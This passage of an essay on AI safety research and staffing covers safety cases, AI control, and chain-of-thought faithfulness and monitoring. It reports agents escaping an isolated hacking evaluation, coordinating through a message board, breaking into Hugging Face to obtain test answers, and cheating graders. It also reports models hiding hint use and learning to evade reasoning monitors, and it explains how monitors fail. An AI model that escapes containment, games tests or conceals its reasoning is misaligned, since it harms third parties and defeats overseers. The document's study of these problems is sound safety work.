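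Some potential reviewers also have interests of their own. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, so this doesn't show that its work will be biased. But the companies choose their own assessors, and an assessor who wants another contract has a reason to soften its criticism.

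These examples suggest a shortage, but no published figures show how long employers search for such people or how good the rejected candidates are. Independent reviewing may be limited more by access than by hiring. Ten more assessors would add little if OpenAI approved the same few conversations for all of them. Within companies, the limit may be the number of posts, since nobody can take a job as a safety-case engineer until a company decides it needs one.

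### Three objections and the replies

By the time a company writes a safety case, it has usually paid for the model and wants to use it. Giving several leaders a veto helps only if one of them is willing to disappoint colleagues by using it. If performance reviews cover safety cases, research managers could take the cases more seriously, but could also be tempted to make them look finished. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what it called a loss of control, and a company facing such a lawsuit may not want to write down doubts that the state could quote in court.

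An outside reviewer who can publish is the best check on a safety case, but METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's progress shows that publishing may not be enough. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a lot from it, and that co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details would have shown rivals how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the public now has to trust METR about the missing parts. A second assessor with full access could check them without publishing them.

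Another objection is that the science can't yet support the claims. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thought a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades. He recommended that companies publish rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with products. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed.

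His approach works well for early drafts, when a mistake does little harm, but less well when the company is about to use the draft to justify a risky training run. If the evidence can't support the claim that the run is safe, the writers should say so, and the company should reduce the model's access or wait. The lack of science is a reason to distrust confident safety cases, but not a good reason to stop writing them.

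Others worry that the paperwork will displace work that lowers the risk. This could easily happen if the same few engineers write the case and build the monitors. But many of the tasks in OpenAI's guidelines, such as attacking the containment and testing the automatic pause, both reduce risk directly and produce evidence for the case. A company could limit the time its engineers spend on the document by writing only the parts that might change a decision and hiring someone else to maintain it.

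### Evidence from other industries

There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Feakins and colleagues point out that influential AI papers justify safety cases by citing their use in other dangerous industries. Wide use in those industries wouldn't show that the method works, even if AI developers copied it faithfully.

Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. It also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, and companies changed their equipment and procedures, so nobody can credit a later improvement to safety cases alone. The Nimrod inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss is an informed judgement about one aircraft. In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, found no real evidence that regulation based on safety cases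 worked better than other kinds.

Other methods have good records too. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the American navy introduced strict requirements for design, materials and testing, backed by frequent audits. It has not lost a submarine certified under that programme. An AI company could adopt similar fixed requirements alongside a safety case, such as OpenAI's rule against live internet access during training. An auditor can check such a rule without judging a long argument, but the rule protects only against dangers its writers foresaw.

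## The shortage in AI control

Developers can't yet verify that a very capable model is aligned. A model might behave well in every test because it has the right goals or because it has recognised the tests. AISI points out that ordinary safeguards against misuse don't solve this problem, because they weren't designed to resist a model trying to defeat them. Control is therefore a second safeguard in case alignment has failed and nobody has noticed.

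Supporters of AI control expect it to matter most for agents working inside AI companies. These agents write training code, run experiments on the company's computers and help build later models. A misaligned agent could steal weights or sabotage its successor, while a customer's chatbot has access to far less. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn therefore wanted companies to prioritize sensitive monitoring of internal agents over monitoring of ordinary chatbots.

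### The claims of shortage

Hobbhahn wanted a hundred times as much control work as Redwood Research was doing, for two main reasons. Researchers had mostly tested control on small tasks or on models that hardly acted as agents, and they had not settled what the attackers and defenders in those tests should be allowed to do. He gave no calculation for the hundredfold figure, so it means little more than "very much more".

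Chaver found only 6 to 20 contributors to the protection of computer systems from rogue AI. She called the work "very neglected" and thought that people outside the AI safety community were highly unlikely to do it. She said policymakers didn't yet take the subject very seriously, whereas defence against AI-assisted hacking already had mainstream attention and was likely to get government money.

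Part of Chaver's prediction now looks too pessimistic. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advised companies to limit their agents' permissions, monitor their actions and name someone to respond when an agent misbehaves, according to TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*. Ordinary security firms can sell this help. They have less reason to study a model that deliberately deceives its developer, so she may still be right about that part of the work.

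### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of exercises, to measure how well several models could hack. OpenAI had cut the models off from the internet and meant them to work separately. They found flaws in a shared software service, left one another messages there and used it to get online. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

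Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. One of its teams had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the same service in early July didn't know about the board. OpenAI already ran monitors on agents' reasoning in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests.

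### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's training schedule is the best evidence of demand. The company first stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one by one. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August. On 18 August, many experiments with Astra, its next model, were waiting to be moved to more secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A few more of the right engineers would be worth a great deal to a company whose most valuable experiments are waiting for engineering work to finish.

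OpenAI also requires monitoring whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. For Astra, the rule covers all tool use. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The staffing changes are harder to interpret. OpenAI moved people to security, safety and alignment but did not say how many. At the end of July it reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the team's duties among senior staff elsewhere in the company, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. That autumn it dismissed safety staff including Korbak and Mikita Balesni, both members of the Hugging Face investigation, according to Forlini (2026) in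 *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the incident, but it lost two people who knew the case well.

The company also says its new measures are not only a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was preparing for Astra's hacking abilities at the same time, so the extra work cannot all be attributed to the break-in.

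### Research or ordinary security work

I think the events of July 2026 are much better evidence that AI control needs people to run safeguards than that it needs people to invent them. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. In another OpenAI experiment, adding the instructions and software that customers get made the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Much of the protection already existed, but nobody had applied it here. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance described the failure to TechTarget as "a sandbox with a hole" in a system that apparently had no monitoring.

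The replay probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve their detection of this kind of behaviour. A breach in September was a fairer test. A model in training got onto the internet through a configuration mistake, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

Neither case shows whether safeguards would stop a model that was carefully hiding its actions from people. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found little evidence that the July agents tried to deceive human reviewers, although they did try to satisfy the automated grader. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus notes that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and that the system was cheating on an assigned task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Anyone who wants more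 research on deceptive models has to argue for it on other grounds.

### The missing people

| People needed | What they do | Where the posts are |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineers | Isolate agents and limit what they can reach | Mostly inside companies, with some design and testing work outside |
| Builders of test environments | Imitate a frontier company's code and computers, and create realistic attackers | Companies, AISI, nonprofits and universities |
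| Monitoring staff | Build, tune and run monitors on live activity | Inside companies |
| Incident responders | Judge alerts and stop dangerous runs | Inside companies |
| Outside assessors | Check whether the monitoring works | Independent groups, with a company's permission |

The security engineers have to assume that an agent is trying to escape and that any single service may fail. OpenAI's new design uses separate layers of isolation for this reason. Chaver wants the same mid-career engineers for this work as for protecting weights, so the two areas compete for staff. However, good isolation helps both.

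Realistic test environments are hard to build for anyone who has never seen an AI company's research systems, so a former employee or someone on a placement at one would have an advantage. Test builders also have to decide what an agent should do when it can't succeed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for help or stopping safely, so somebody has to build tasks that teach this.

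Monitoring needs steady engineering more than new theory. The monitoring teams that Hobbhahn proposed would collect good examples, set alarm thresholds, study the results and make the monitors efficient. He expected the simplest monitors to add almost no cost. OpenAI's full system, which uses larger models to investigate suspicious cases, uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. This overhead gives companies a commercial reason to hire. At that rate, a company that spends $500 million a year on monitored computing would spend another $100 million on the monitors. A team of 20 that reduced the overhead to 15% would save $25 million a year, enough to cover salaries and other costs of $1 million per person.

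Incident responders need an unusual combination of knowledge: enough about models to see what an agent is trying to do, and enough about networks to see how far it could get. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first treated the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded that misaligned behaviour had driven it. Responders also need authority. In May the people who saw the warning signs did not get them to those who could act, and OpenAI has since been working out which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a run.

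This work also needs a minimum number of staff. Keeping one person at a desk at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping one person each from safety, security and research on duty would take about 13 people, more than the ten full-time staff counted at Redwood in 2025. Paging people at home requires fewer extra staff, but the company still has to train them and arrange cover.

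These jobs may not last. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, and wants severe alerts to eventually shut down a run automatically. A newcomer would probably do better to learn to design and test such systems than to specialise in reading alerts.

People outside the companies can still do useful work. AISI has recruited researchers and engineers to work on control, and has offered academics and nonprofits grants of up to £200,000, enough for perhaps one or two people for a year. METR's work inside OpenAI will include assessing monitoring, according to ITPro, and OpenAI has promised the assessors access to monitoring systems and source code where their work requires it. But an assessor can't run the night shift or repair the network, so most of the demand revealed in July is for company employees. None of the published accounts shows how long such posts stay vacant.

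### The case against adding people

AISI doubts that control will scale, because the work would become too difficult for human auditors. If no auditor can fully understand the code an agent produces, hiring more auditors won't let the company approve it confidently. As with weight security, a superintelligent AI might also get past any defence or persuade people to help it.

Supporters reply that control has to work only until the first AIs that match top researchers have done much of the alignment work. In Hobbhahn's scenario, these AIs would do 100 years of human safety research in less than one year. This requires a period when AI is capable enough to do the research but still weak enough for people to supervise, and nobody knows how long that period would last. It also assumes, as Hobbhahn acknowledges, that company leaders would use the AI for safety instead of their next product. The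 July agents often wrote their intentions down plainly, so the period of useful supervision had probably not ended by then. They also found previously unknown security flaws, which suggests that companies shouldn't wait long to make use of this period.

Good safeguards may also encourage a company to run a model it would otherwise have left off. OpenAI's response fits this worry, since it paused experiments, added controls and then began restarting the experiments. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that better infrastructure and safeguards would not be enough and that OpenAI had to fix the training that produced the behaviour. Marcus expects every guardrail to let some bad behaviour through and called for a slowdown or a pause.

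Hobbhahn assumes that a company will use the model anyway. If so, safeguards at least reduce the harm. Mowshowitz concedes that nobody knows how to fix the training, so a company that keeps going needs some other protection in the meantime. Monitoring can also show researchers what to fix. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the July model, it found that agents had probed systems outside their task more often as training went on, and that training had rewarded this.

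False reassurance is most worrying when a company hasn't decided in advance which findings would make it stop. A control team that can halt a run reduces risk, but one that can only send reports may mostly make managers more comfortable.

The effect of expanding AI control on alignment research depends on where the new staff come from. If control grew by 30 people, all from the rest of a technical field of about 600, the other areas would lose roughly 5% of their staff. Security engineers and incident responders can come from cloud companies and banks, so hiring them doesn't take people away from alignment research. The machine-learning researchers who create realistic attackers are harder to find outside the field, and alignment teams want them too. AISI recruits for both control and alignment, and considers alignment necessary for more capable systems. A funder who shares that view could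 pay for experienced security staff to learn about AI before trying to hire anyone away from an alignment team.

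## Measuring whether a chain of thought is faithful

Many control systems rely on a second model that reads an agent's written reasoning, so they work only if that reasoning is informative. Researchers often assume that it is. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought in a model or dataset also treated them as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, 16 of 42 did. Experiments since 2023 have found many cases where the written reasoning leaves out what drove the answer, but a monitor can often still detect the behaviour.

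### Three properties that can come apart

A chain of thought is readable if a person or another model can follow it. It is faithful if it reports what led the model to its answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect the behaviour that matters, such as cheating.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives an invented example of a chain of thought that is readable and monitorable but unfaithful. A model is given a hard maths problem, and its instructions contain a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This is unfaithful because the numbers came from the clue, not a dream. Any reader can still see that the model didn't solve the problem, which makes the chain of thought monitorable.

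A monitor can fail even when a chain of thought is clearly written. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a small open model look for security flaws in code. In one case, the model wrote that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program set aside too little memory. The explanation was easy to follow but wrong, because the functions that copy the text stop at the same null character. Three OpenAI models, given the code and the reference answer, all accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it. Over 59 cases, the three models' joint verdict matched the human one 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time.

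### The hint test

The most common test of faithfulness has four steps:

1. Ask the model a set of multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
2. Ask them again with a hint that points to a different option. The hint might be a professor's opinion, or an answer in what looks like the question's metadata.
3. Keep only the questions where the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Read the reasoning for those questions and count how often it mentions the hint.

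Suppose the model switches to the hinted option on 200 of 1,000 questions, and its reasoning mentions the hint on 50 of those 200. The faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 800 questions don't count, although the hint may have influenced the reasoning on some of them without changing the answer.

Some switches would have happened without the hint, because models don't always give the same answer twice. To estimate how many, a researcher can ask the original questions again with no hint. If each question has four options, 60 answers change, and the changes spread evenly over the other three options, about 20 would match the hint by chance. If none of those 20 mentions the hint, the corrected rate is 50 out of the remaining 180, or 28%. But a model can mention a hint without using it. If all 20 chance switches mention it, the corrected rate is 30 out of 180, or 17%.

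Chance alone can change many of a model's answers. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 science questions twice, with no clue to the answers. It got 52 wrong the first time, but got 16 of those right the second time. Anthropic's early version of the test would have counted such a change from wrong to right as proof that the model had used a clue. Anthropic later corrected for guessing, but assumed that the model was equally likely to guess any option. A model that has narrowed four options to two, including the hinted one, will pick the hinted one more often than one time in four.

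Repeated sampling gives a better estimate. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts an outcome as caused by a hint only if the outcome would not have occurred without the hint. Suppose a model picks the hinted option in 6 of 30 attempts without the hint and 18 of 30 with it. The hint then accounts for about 12 of the 18, though we can't identify which ones.

Judging whether the reasoning "mentions" the hint is also hard. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A difference between 25% and 28% therefore means very little. With 200 switches, sampling error alone gives a measured 25% a range of about 19% to 31%.

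### Tests that change the reasoning

A hint test can't show whether the model used the reasoning it wrote. To find out, researchers change the text, or the model's stored representation of it, and see whether the answer changes.

| Change | What a different answer suggests | What the test can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | The missing steps mattered | Whether the steps gave the real reasons for the answer |
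| Insert a mistake | The model was using that step | If the answer stays the same, whether the model ignored the step or corrected it |
| Reword the text | The exact words mattered, not only their meaning | If the answer stays the same, whether the model used the text at all |
| Replace the text with dots | The text as a whole contributed | Which part mattered, or whether the strange input confused the model |
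| Train the model to forget one step | The answer depended on what that step contains | Whether the training damaged other knowledge |

Lanham and colleagues used several of these methods on Claude models in 2023. According to Young, they found that the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that they also found that a model with 13 billion parameters relied on its reasoning more than models with 810 million or 175 billion. A likely explanation is that the smallest models can't make good use of written steps and the largest often don't need them. If so, a model could score lower on this kind of test simply because it had become better at answering the questions.

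In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) compared the two approaches on three small models. The hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful. Replacing those same chains with dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. For one model, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step the model could not forget without changing its answer. They also found that a hint can alter the reasoning, and through it the answer, without the model mentioning the hint.

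So these chains may have influenced the answers despite the missing mention, but that wouldn't make them honest explanations. A model that has seen a professor's opinion might write a one-sided argument for the professor's answer and then follow that argument. Deleting the argument would change the answer, but someone reading it wouldn't learn about the professor.

Researchers can also change an open model's internal activity. Li and colleagues found a pattern of activity that accompanied the written step of identifying a security flaw. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed the verdict in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the written step and the verdict share an internal cause, although 15 is not far above 11. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most frontier models.

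### What hint tests have found

The first influential hint study, by Turpin and colleagues, came out in 2023, before companies trained models to reason at length. It compared similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the result: the feature affected the final answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it. These models were only asked to think step by step, so it was reasonable to hope that later models, trained to use their reasoning, would do better.

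Anthropic tested this in 2025 with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and information the model was not supposed to have. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young. The unfaithful chains were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the omissions weren't simply due to a lack of space. In a related experiment, models rewarded during training for exploiting hints learned to do so, but mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

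Young repeated the six-hint test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. Hints that appealed to consistency were mentioned least often, at 35.5%.

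The highest of these rates are far above Anthropic's, but the two studies used different models and different judges, so they don't show that reasoning became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. The type of hint also matters a lot. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a harmful hint in 94.6% of cases and a helpful one in fewer than 2%. METR found that even small changes in how a clue was presented could change the result. A single percentage therefore describes how a model did on one particular test more than how faithful its reasoning is in general.

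Young also counted keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. He may be right, but final answers are also usually much shorter, and most users don't want a list of everything the model considered. An overseer who sees only the final answer will miss most of the evidence.

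### METR's harder clues

METR suspected that the usual hints were too easy. If a model can process "the answer is A" at once, it doesn't have to write anything about it. Dangerous plans, such as secretly sabotaging a project, would probably take more thought. So METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some gave the answer directly, while others required the model to count the letters in a sentence or solve a brainteaser from an email.

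The researchers also made guessing almost impossible by replacing multiple-choice questions with difficult maths problems whose answers were whole numbers, and by using only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then gave the right answer, it had almost certainly used the clue. They measured a clue's difficulty by asking the model to solve it without written reasoning, and counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model succeeded no more than 1% of the time.

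METR collected 21,272 runs with clues of that kind, from two Claude models and one Qwen model. The model plausibly failed both to show its main steps and to mention the clue in only three of those runs. This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. A chain of thought passed if it contained every major step, even if the model lied about where the numbers came from, as in the dream example. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful, even on hard clues.

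METR then gave OpenAI's o3 model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model that wrote the reasoning had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. On clues that the models could understand without written reasoning, it caught 99% on average. The reasoning was often unfaithful in those cases, but o3 could detect that the model hadn't worked out the answer.

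These are excellent rates for an experiment, but a company looking for rare behaviour would need better ones. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves the behaviour. In 100,000 runs, this monitor would catch about 99 of the 100 real cases and raise about 3,800 false alarms, so only one alert in 39 would be genuine. A second, more expensive check could separate the real cases from the false alarms, if the company could afford it.

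The experiment was also artificial in ways that may have made detection easier. Without special instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unusual prompt to push the models to use them. The runs with clues involved problems the model couldn't solve, while the comparison runs involved problems it could, so the monitor may partly have learned to recognise a model that was struggling. METR presents the study as a reason to keep investigating chains of thought, not as proof that companies can rely on them.

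### OpenAI's monitorability scores

In the tests by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, one model does a task and a second answers a question about what it did. There are three types:

- In an intervention test, the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
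- In an outcome test, the researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that the score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. Flagging everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases, and tossing a coin scores 0.25. METR's detector would score about 0.96, though its tasks were different.

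Researchers running intervention tests want to score only the questions where the hint had a real effect. But if they use the same answers to select and score those questions, they will favour cases where chance exaggerated the effect. Using one set of answers for selection and another for scoring avoids this bias. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI's public tests were run outside the company with this two-stage method, using 30 responses with and without each change. The Beam model matched GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tasks and on one test of cheating.

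The same tests give discouraging results for a frontier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses three monitors to compare Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol: one reads only the chain of thought, one sees only actions and outputs, and one sees everything. For both models, a monitor with access to the reasoning did much better than one limited to actions. But Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol for most text lengths when the monitor read only the reasoning, and generally scored lower when the monitor saw everything.

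Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, often omitted the evidence that the monitor needed, and were sometimes empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap largely closed on several tasks but remained on others. In a test that included patients' opinions in health questions, those opinions shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In coding tasks with no legitimate solution, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way round the rule.

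OpenAI doesn't regard the wording in the coding tasks as clear evidence of deliberate concealment. In the health test, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Young found the reverse pattern in open models, where the reasoning contained more of the evidence than the answer. A monitor that reads both the reasoning and the answer would catch some cases that it would miss by reading only one.

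Even these scores can mislead. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor saw only actions, but in one task this was because Astra hid stolen figures clumsily, in conspicuous comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, hid them well. Some other differences came from the monitor's mistakes. OpenAI's results fit better with Li and colleagues' view that monitorability is a property of a model and a monitor together than with *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, which treats it as a property of the model, whatever the monitor's ability. A company that changes its monitor should therefore run the tests again.

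### Why the results conflict

The studies' results differ mostly because they examine different kinds of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to write out its reasoning from its tendency to do so. The need arises because most frontier models are Transformers, which process each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes something down and reads it back, so any sufficiently long series of steps must pass through the written text.

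A model doesn't need written reasoning to use an easy hint. It can take in a professor's opinion in a single pass through its layers, so whether it mentions the opinion depends only on its tendency to do so. The studies by Anthropic and Young found that this tendency is often weak. METR tested clues that were too hard to use without written steps, and the steps nearly always appeared. Both results can be right. The low rates of mention are a good reason to doubt that a model's reasoning will reveal a simple bias, such as favouring job applicants of one sex, but they give little reason to expect the reasoning to leave out a complicated plan.

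Models also differ in how much they need to write down their reasoning, and that need can shrink. AISI, which tested Astra for OpenAI, estimated that without written reasoning Astra could solve half of the competition maths problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, so AISI warns that its estimate could be too high. Even if the true figure were half as large, Astra might be able to do a task without writing any reasoning when the older GPT-5.6 Sol had to write it out. METR's 2025 results therefore can't be assumed to hold for Astra without new tests.

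Korbak and colleagues note that even on hard tasks, a model that has to write down some of its reasoning doesn't necessarily have to write down all of it, so it could show harmless calculations and leave out its purpose. The most serious harms also may not always require difficult reasoning. For example, an agent with permission to delete a company's backups could do great damage with one short command.

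A further source of conflict is what people infer when the hint is missing. There are several explanations besides concealment:

- The switch happened by chance.
- The model used the hint without representing it as a reason that it could report.
- It had many reasons and wrote down only some of them.
- The judge missed an indirect mention.

Zaman and Srivastava tried to separate incomplete accounts from misleading ones by sampling many answers to the same question. They reasoned that a model that merely leaves things out should mention the hint in some of its attempts. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time, while the other two did so less than 50% of the time. When the hint was in metadata or visual patterns, extra attempts hardly raised the rate.

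This is good evidence that the model can sometimes report a professor's influence, but it offers little reassurance about monitoring. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be about 89%. A monitor normally sees only one attempt, so it would miss the hint 87% of the time. The difference between omission and deceit matters for studying how models explain themselves, but either can let a harmful action through.

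A monitor's success can also be misleading. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether a monitor could tell when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. It could on a small set of cases, but so could a simple rule that used only the final answer, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. Any claim that chains of thought help with oversight should include a comparison with a monitor without access to them, as OpenAI's tests do.

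### Who can make these measurements

Hint tests on open models are cheap. *Lie to Me* has one named author, Young, who ran all 12 models through a commercial service. Funding another such study would probably add less than funding one that measures behaviour closer to real misuse, such as an agent cheating on a long coding task.

It is harder for outsiders to measure faithfulness in the newest closed models, because companies often show users a summary instead of the raw reasoning. Li and colleagues note that a summary can leave out hesitation and changes of mind that would be useful to a monitor. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. Apollo Research had access to Astra's raw reasoning for two days but had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for comparison. AISI also read Astra's raw reasoning and found it generally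 understandable, but more compressed than earlier models' reasoning and with more unclear phrases.

Even with full access, it is hard to know what a model did in each run. METR could be fairly sure when a model had used a clue because it had designed the problems to reveal this, but nobody knows in advance what the model was doing in the cases where monitoring would be most useful. Researchers can pay experts to judge, but this is slow and still leaves doubt. Two human reviewers agreed only moderately on the code analyses that Li and colleagues collected, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who can settle such cases, or design tasks whose results a program can check, would improve these measurements more than people who can only run the existing tests.

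## Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Researchers can measure how much a model's written reasoning helps a monitor, but this depends largely on developers' choices. Developers can make the reasoning less readable by basing rewards on the reasoning text, training for a long time on results alone, pushing for shorter reasoning, or building a model that reasons in internal numbers instead of words.

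### Rewarding the text itself

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each of the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose the grader also reads the reasoning and deducts points whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model can avoid the deduction by not cheating or by not writing about it. If cheating still earns points on the task, training may favour a model that cheats without mentioning it.

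In experiments by Emmons and colleagues, models with enough training against a monitor learned to evade it completely. Weaker pressure on the reasoning can arise by accident. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers may also change its reasoning. Even if a monitor's verdicts never affect a score, developers may use them to find and repair exercises where the model cheats. The cheating that remains will then tend to be the kind the monitor missed.

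OpenAI tries to keep the chain of thought away from its automated graders but has failed at least once. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of the mistake. OpenAI now has a system for detecting such errors, and the company concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. The reviewer thought the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have justified. A small amount of grading may therefore do little harm, but nobody has established how much is safe.

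There is also a case for deliberately grading a model's reasoning. Checking each step might teach the model to reason more safely, or help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and Google, accepts that this could prove to be the right approach even if it makes the reasoning harder to monitor.

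### Training on results alone

Training that grades only the answer gives a model no direct incentive to hide its reasoning, but also none to keep it in plain English. The model starts out writing as people do because it learned from human text. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which models drifted away from legible English after this kind of training, and worry that much longer training could do the same to frontier models.

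Early evidence was reassuring. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning at the scale of OpenAI's 2025 models had not materially reduced monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* argues that training on checkable answers can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor without extra effort. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models struggle to change how they reason when a user asks them to, so they probably can't disguise their reasoning from a monitor either.

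Six months later, Astra could often control its chain of thought in ways those models could not. OpenAI's test pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to OpenAI's system card. One instruction was to think about anything except the question, and Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a mug near the window, then answered correctly. Astra's control over its reasoning increased especially during reinforcement learning, a pattern OpenAI had not seen in earlier models.

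OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also found that both reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. But in some of the tests, models with more control were no better at evading a monitor, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. In the mug example, the model was asked for a fact, which it may simply have remembered. For now, the main danger is from harmful tasks that need little written reasoning.

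### Pressure for shorter reasoning

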